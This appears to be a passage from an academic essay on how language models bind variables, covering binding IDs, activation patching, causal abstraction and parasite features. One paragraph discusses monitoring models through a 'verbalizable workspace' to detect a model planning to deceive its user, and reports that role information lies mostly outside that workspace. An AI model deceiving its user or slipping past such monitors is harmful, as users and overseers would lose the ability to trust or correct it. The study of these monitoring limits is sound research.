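The sceptical reading predicts that binding should fail on unfamiliar combinations, but in simple lists it doesn't. The lists pair names and countries arbitrarily, and tags from a task about coloured shapes restored most of a model's accuracy on capital cities. The objection about training data doesn't support the sceptical reading either. A transformer always learns how to compute attention from training, as people learn grammar partly from experience, and it can still apply what it learned to pairs that the training data never contained. The sceptical reading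 is therefore probably wrong about lists of pairs. It could still be right about roles such as agent and patient, because Zhou's edits to slots used only active sentences, where a code for word order would give the same answers.

### Role, variable or pointer

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret an index shared by two items. The index is more like a row number in a database. It can't be a role, because the two people in "Alice loves Bob" have different roles but would share the index of that fact. Zhou's code for slots, which distinguishes a question about the lover from one about the loved, would then be like the column heading. Row and column together identify one cell, and Smolensky's method can combine a vector for the fact and a vector for the slot into a single role.

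A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, often replaces a variable's name with a memory address, so a pointer can be the form that a variable takes inside a machine. A sceptic's objection that a row number is only a pointer therefore does not show that it isn't a variable. The index counts as a variable if the model uses it as a program uses one, which requires the model to hold a reference without holding the value, use the result of one lookup in another operation, recognise the same item in two facts, and find the new value after a change. The evidence for the first ability is strong, because in the lookback experiments the pointer arrived many layers before the word. Feng and Steinhardt's questions about favourite colours show that models can make some use of a lookup's result in further reasoning. Experiments have hardly tested the last two abilities, apart from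 the mixed results on boxes.

What the index represents also matters. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) summarises three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The order index meets all three. It tracks the place of a fact, the model uses it to find the answer, and when researchers change it, the model acts on the wrong fact.

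What the index represents, then, is that a fact came second in the text. It doesn't represent what that fact states.

Researchers who steer a model can easily conclude that they have found a code for a role when they have found a code for an answer. Dawlah and colleagues showed this in a small part of the residual stream called the verbalizable workspace, whose directions correspond to words that the model is inclined to produce. Some researchers hope to monitor models by reading this workspace. Dawlah and colleagues point out that a monitor would need to detect roles, because the same concepts are involved when a model plans to deceive its user and when a user plans to deceive the model.

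They found a direction that separates sentences in which a person, such as the doctor, is the agent from sentences in which the doctor is the patient (the one acted on). They then pushed the model's vector both ways along this direction while it read each kind of sentence and answered a question about who did what. If a push towards "agent" makes the model name the doctor more often, the model may now represent the doctor as the agent, or the push may simply make the word "doctor" more likely. If the push changes the role, it should matter most where the doctor has the other role, since it can add little where the doctor is already the agent. The gap between the model's answers to the two kinds of sentence should therefore shrink. If the push only makes the word more likely, both answers should shift together and the gap should stay the same.

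Steering along a "role direction" in the workspace changed the answers of two of the three models, but in none did it shrink the gap more than control steering of equal strength. Linear probes could still read the roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream, but the workspace yielded less information about roles than a random subspace of the same size. When Dawlah and colleagues deleted the ten most active workspace directions, binding suffered specifically in Gemma-3-27B-IT but not in the other two models. So in at least two of the models, the role code lies mainly outside the workspace, and steering within the workspace changed what the model reported without changing what it had bound.

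Zhou's edits are less open to this doubt, because the same slot change led to a different person's name in every text and random directions almost never worked. They still can't show that the model treats Bob as one individual across two facts. Researchers could test this with a text such as "Alice loves Bob. Bob loves Carol. Dan loves Eve. Eve loves Frank." and the question "Whom does the person Alice loves love?" The right answer is Carol. If researchers edited only the first fact, so that the model treated Alice as loving Eve, the answer should change to Frank if the model uses the result of the first lookup to start the second. The questions about colours came close to this test, but no one in them was the object of one relation and the subject of another. If the answer changed to Frank in an ordinary language model, and the same edit also worked when the text said "Bob is loved by Alice",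 a sceptic would have little reason to call the index a mere pointer. If the answer stayed at Carol, the model would more likely be matching the words of the question to separate facts.

### Lost memory or wrong operation

Fodor and Pylyshyn held that people lose track of long sentences because their memory is limited, not because they lack competence. A defender of binding can give the same explanation when a language model confuses the ninth and tenth pairs in a list of twenty. People also recall the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle.

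The resemblance to human memory is weak evidence alone, because similar errors can have different causes. Ravulapalli and Chadha's small models did best on early pairs but had no advantage on the last ones. The details of the errors are more informative. In the lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, a patched model tended to answer with an item near the intended position. This suggests that it correctly retrieved items by position but had an imprecise value for the position. When the other signals agreed with the position, the model's answers were consistent. When Guo and colleagues increased attention to the current value of a reassigned variable, some models became much more accurate, so the right value was already available to them.

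A sceptic can reply that a symbol system would have no position that is "partly the ninth and partly the tenth". The formula fitted to these lists includes a bell curve, and it predicted the patched answers far better than a rule that always fetches the item at the given place. Geiger and colleagues discuss this kind of choice. When a network nearly matches a simple algorithm, it always exactly matches a more complicated one that includes the errors. Strictly speaking, the network implements the complicated one. The simple algorithm may still be the better explanation if it predicts more new cases, or if the larger system corrects departures from it as errors.

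Whether the first condition holds depends on what we want to predict. The simple rule predicts the answers to ordinary questions about short lists, but we need the formula to predict answers when the signals conflict. The second condition has some support in the lists, where the name or a direct pointer can make up for a vague position. It is therefore reasonable to explain these errors by saying that the model has a competence for binding that memory limits obscure, though the evidence doesn't require this reading.

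Global removal is a different kind of failure. The text about the two pills has only a few objects and one operation, so there is little to forget, yet when a pill is removed from Box 0, the model also drops the pill from Box 3. "Remove the pill from Box 0" has two arguments, an object and a box, but the model carries out an operation that takes only the object. A longer memory or a more precise index wouldn't supply the missing argument. Tang and colleagues could often restore the pill by deleting the remove tag, which suggests that the model had kept the information about Box 3 and then applied the wrong rule to it.

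The two failures may still be related. Llama-3.1-70B made the error about half as often as the smaller CodeLlama, so better models may learn the operation with both arguments and use it alongside the tag. Models also kept track of which box held what when the text swapped the boxes' contents. A defender could say that a general method exists and that reliance on the tag interferes with it. Global removal would then resemble a slip by a person who knows the rule, although the error itself follows a definite rule.

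Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence for competence, that people do better with pencil and paper, suggests a way to decide. Researchers could ask a model to write out the current pairs or the contents of every box after each sentence, before it answers. Errors from lost memory should then mostly disappear, because the model never has to search a long list for an old fact. Global removal should persist if it is a wrong operation, since a model that ignores the box would write the wrong contents for Box 3 as soon as the text removes the pill. If global removal also disappears, the model has the right operation but fails to apply it when it can't write out the steps. If mistakes in the middle of long lists remain even when the model can write, a sceptic would have good grounds to doubt that it has a general method for binding pairs.

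### What a successful patch identifies

The arguments so far rely on interventions, and a successful intervention may seem to show which algorithm a network runs. Researchers who study causal abstraction make this idea precise by writing down an algorithm with named variables, such as "place of the fact", and mapping those variables to parts of the network's vectors. They then change a variable in the algorithm and the matching part of the network. If the two give the same answers under all such changes, the network implements the algorithm. Distributed alignment search learns the map by adjusting it until the answers agree as often as possible.

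Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be as complicated as we like, because under mild assumptions a suitable map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. One assumption is that no two inputs produce the same vector. The vector then contains everything about the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from it, even if the network doesn't, and choose a new vector that leads to the desired answer.

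They also showed this in practice, with a task about names. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second in the opening sentence. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly even when their weights were still random. It also matched trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that can't do the task.

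The match was poor, though, when the names in the test differed from those used to train the map. Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this weakness. They accept the theorem, and they accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives researchers control over the answers. But they deny that every such implementation explains anything, because an explanation should predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

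Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures of faces show the same relation, for instance whether both pairs match. If the child does this by comparing the faces within each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work with arrows in place of faces. If the child fails with arrows, the original test didn't show the ability we thought it did. A mapping that relies on codes foreign to how the system works is unlikely to pass such a test.

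The binding studies are in a better position than the theorem implies. Feng and Steinhardt used averages taken from other texts, as Zhou did, rather than training a map to produce the answers they wanted. Edits with averages can fail, as Li and Webb's mostly did in an accurate network with a small vocabulary, whereas unrestricted maps succeed even on untrained networks.

McCoy and colleagues fitted their equation to the network's vectors, not to its answers after an edit. They also tested it on artificial networks whose workings they knew, where it predicted unseen combinations of roles and fillers only when the network combined them systematically.

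Simple maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a learned linear map can join two unrelated directions. For example, a vector might hold two numbers, one for the gender of a sentence's subject and one that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model never uses the first number to choose the verb. With invented values, "the man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1). Both take a singular verb because the second number is negative.

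Suppose the map's "feature" is the diagonal direction (1, 1), and researchers copy its value from the woman's sentence into the man's. The two vectors differ by (4, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2). Adding it to the man's vector gives (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". An experimenter could conclude that gender controls the number of the verb, although neither sentence was plural and the model has no such rule. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature.

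They found parasites in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation of the vectors. One of these parasites had looked like a variable for the carry in addition, such as the 1 carried from the ones column to the tens when adding 27 and 64. Researchers had proposed that a model might keep such a variable, and a learned map appeared to find one in Llama-3.1-8B. Copying its value from "18 and 11", which has no carry, could change the answer from 91 to 81.

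Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This check isn't conclusive by itself, because a model can sometimes make up for a missing part. But the geometry also suggested that the model didn't rely on those dimensions. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. By contrast, for a real feature, such as the agreement between a verb and its subject, the inputs already lay on the side that matched their own answers.

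The same check applies to binding IDs. When Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs the same tag, the model's accuracy fell to chance. Removing a parasite wouldn't have this effect. Adding an average difference is also less likely to create a parasite than copying a learned feature, because the average contains a component that steers the answer only if the model's own vectors move in that direction when the order of the pairs changes. The average may still contain something that only correlates with order, so the controls for distance and for the order of names matter.

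*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm respond identically to interventions, we may not know where the network represents each variable. This applies most to the edits in GPT-OSS, where changing a word's role meant changing vectors at many words in every layer. Those edits show that the model responds to the role, but not where it represents the role.

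A sceptic about patching should therefore ask for more than a high success rate. To test the slot codes, researchers could estimate the change from "lover" to "loved" on active sentences, then apply it, without re-estimating it, to new names, passives and ordinary paragraphs. They could also erase the difference between the two slots while the model answers unedited questions, and check that the model starts to confuse who loves whom but can still tell which fact a question is about. Finally, they could repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, where it should fail. Zhou's fact addresses have passed part of this test, since vectors from lists still worked on paragraphs in all three models, though less often. A slot code that passed the whole test would be hard to dismiss as a product of the method, whereas success only on the sentence form that supplied the code would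 support the sceptic.
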